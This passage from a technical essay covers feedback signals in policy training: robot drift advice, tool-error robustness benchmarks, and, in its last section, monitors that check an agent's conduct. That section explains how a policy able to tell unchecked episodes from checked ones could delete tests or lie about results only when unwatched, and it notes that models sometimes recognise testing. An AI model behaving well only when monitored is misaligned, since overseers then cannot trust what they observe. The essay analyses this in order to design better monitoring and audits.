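Without feedback, the trained policy performs about as well as the original, so it learned nothing about handling a drift on its own. This is probably because the advice is information-bound. The policy receives the current images and the arm's position but not its earlier commands, so it can't compare where the hand went with where it was supposed to go.

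Zhang and colleagues' always-off baseline supports this. They trained it on the corrected movements without the text, using an eighth of the episodes. It succeeded in 0% of attempts under a constant drift and 22% under a random one, worse than the original policy. Corrections for different drifts contradict one another when nothing indicates which drift is present.

When there was no drift, using the feedback lowered the success rate from 96% to 89%, because the language model sometimes reported drift anyway and the policy followed the mistaken advice. Asking for advice only after a failed attempt avoided this loss and still gave 84% success under both kinds of drift. However, this requires a way to detect the failure and put the objects back, which is much easier in a simulator than in a real kitchen.

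It is unclear whether 10% was enough, or even necessary, because no run removed only the samples without feedback. The experiments with two-armed robots can't answer this either, because that system loads the original weights whenever no feedback is active. Its 91% success rate without drift is therefore the original policy's. The switch is outside the network, so the trained part never runs without feedback. This is the safest arrangement for a developer who knows when feedback is on.

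### Training on some faults and testing on others

A robot that gets the message "Feedback: none." has been told that feedback is absent. Tools used by language models more often fail in the middle of a task, after the prompt has described them as working. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models handle this and other common problems, and whether training on some of the problems helps with the rest.

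The researchers altered 199 tool-use questions in 22 ways. Sixteen of these change the text the model reads at the start. For example, the user's question may contain typing errors, two tools may share a name, or a tool's name may misleadingly suggest that it is fast or cheap. The other six make the model's first tool call return an error, such as a timeout, a refused login or a garbled reply. The model then gets another turn and earns full credit if it makes the correct call.

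Zhou and colleagues compared three policies, all trained from Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO. The first was released by an earlier project, ToolRL, which trained it on ordinary questions. Zhou and colleagues trained the other two with the same code, one only on questions altered in the sixteen textual ways and the other on a roughly equal mix of ordinary and altered questions. No tool failed during training for any of the three. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, with the last column calculated from the reported drops.

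| Training | Ordinary questions | After a tool error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary questions | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| Half altered | 65.8 | 42.6 |
| All altered | 64.3 | 41.2 |

Training on altered questions did help with tool errors. An error lowered accuracy by 31.5 points for the policy trained on ordinary questions and by 23.1 points for the one trained entirely on altered questions, which Zhou and colleagues describe as closing about 27% of the gap. However, the drop was only 23.7 points before any of this training. Ordinary training had made the model more fragile, and training on altered questions mainly avoided that harm. After an error, the policy trained on altered questions was still about 4 points more accurate than the untrained model, roughly in line with its gain on ordinary questions.

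Of the 1,194 questions with a tool error, the policy trained on ordinary questions gave up on 380 without another call, often with a remark that the tool seemed to have failed. The policy trained on altered questions gave up on about 240. It made 34 more wrong calls but also answered 106 more questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues conclude from these results that this policy had become more persistent.

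Models should learn to retry in this test, because a correct second call always deserves credit, but not when a tool stays off. Retrying rarely fixes a refused login, for example, and the Countdown policy called a dead calculator 135 times. A test for lasting failures would keep the tool off for the rest of the episode and give credit for finding another way or reporting the fault.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained on typing errors, rewordings and duplicate tools, then tested on misleading names and descriptions. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. It reached 30.3% when training of the same size also included misleading names and descriptions. Training without them therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement that training with them did.

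None of the 22 alterations involves a tool that fails silently, for example by returning yesterday's weather or an empty list with no error message. A silent failure is the clearest case of hidden absence, because the policy still gets what looks like feedback. Whether the policy can notice the failure depends on the kind of help. If a calculator returns 8,360 for 44 × 19, a policy that rounds to 40 × 20 can see that the result is about ten times too large. But a policy that asks for the weather can't check the reply without a second source.

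A trainer could teach the policy to catch tool errors by replacing a random share of tool outputs with plausible wrong ones and rewarding correct final answers. The policy would have to keep enough unaided skill to catch the errors even when the tool appears to be working, which switching policies fail to do. This training could also make the policy distrust good results, so the test would have to include working tools as well.

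### When the withheld signal is a check on conduct

In all these cases, the feedback helps the policy do its task. A trainer may also have a signal that constrains how the policy does the task, such as a monitor that reads an agent's commands and penalises the agent for deleting tests or lying about results. Running the monitor on every episode may cost too much, so the trainer runs it on a random share of episodes.

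Suppose that a dishonest shortcut adds 0.1 to the reward when nobody checks and costs 1 when somebody does. If the monitor checks 20% of episodes and the policy can't tell which, the shortcut changes its average reward by

0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.12

so honesty pays. If the policy can tell, it takes the shortcut only in the unchecked episodes and gains 0.08 on average. Checking more often makes the gain smaller but never turns it into a loss, short of checking every time. A policy trained this way would behave perfectly whenever anyone looked.

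Letting the policy see when feedback is absent therefore helps with tools but hurts with checks, because at almost any p it lets the policy keep its unaided skill as well as any bad conduct the check was meant to remove. To prevent the latter, the trainer needs checked and unchecked episodes to look the same. This is hard to guarantee because the policy can use any difference that predicts the check, including ones the trainer hasn't noticed.

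Current models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such awareness and covers cases in which a model reasons about how it will be graded. It also warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

The method that Zhang and colleagues used on their robot could help to check whether an agent behaves better when it sees signs of a monitor. They kept the situation fixed, reversed the advice and measured how much the planned movement changed. An auditor could likewise keep a task fixed, add or remove signs of a monitor, and compare what the agent does. A large change showed that the robot's training had worked, whereas any improvement in the agent's conduct under the monitor would be a bad result. Finding no change would clear the agent only for the signs that the auditor varied.
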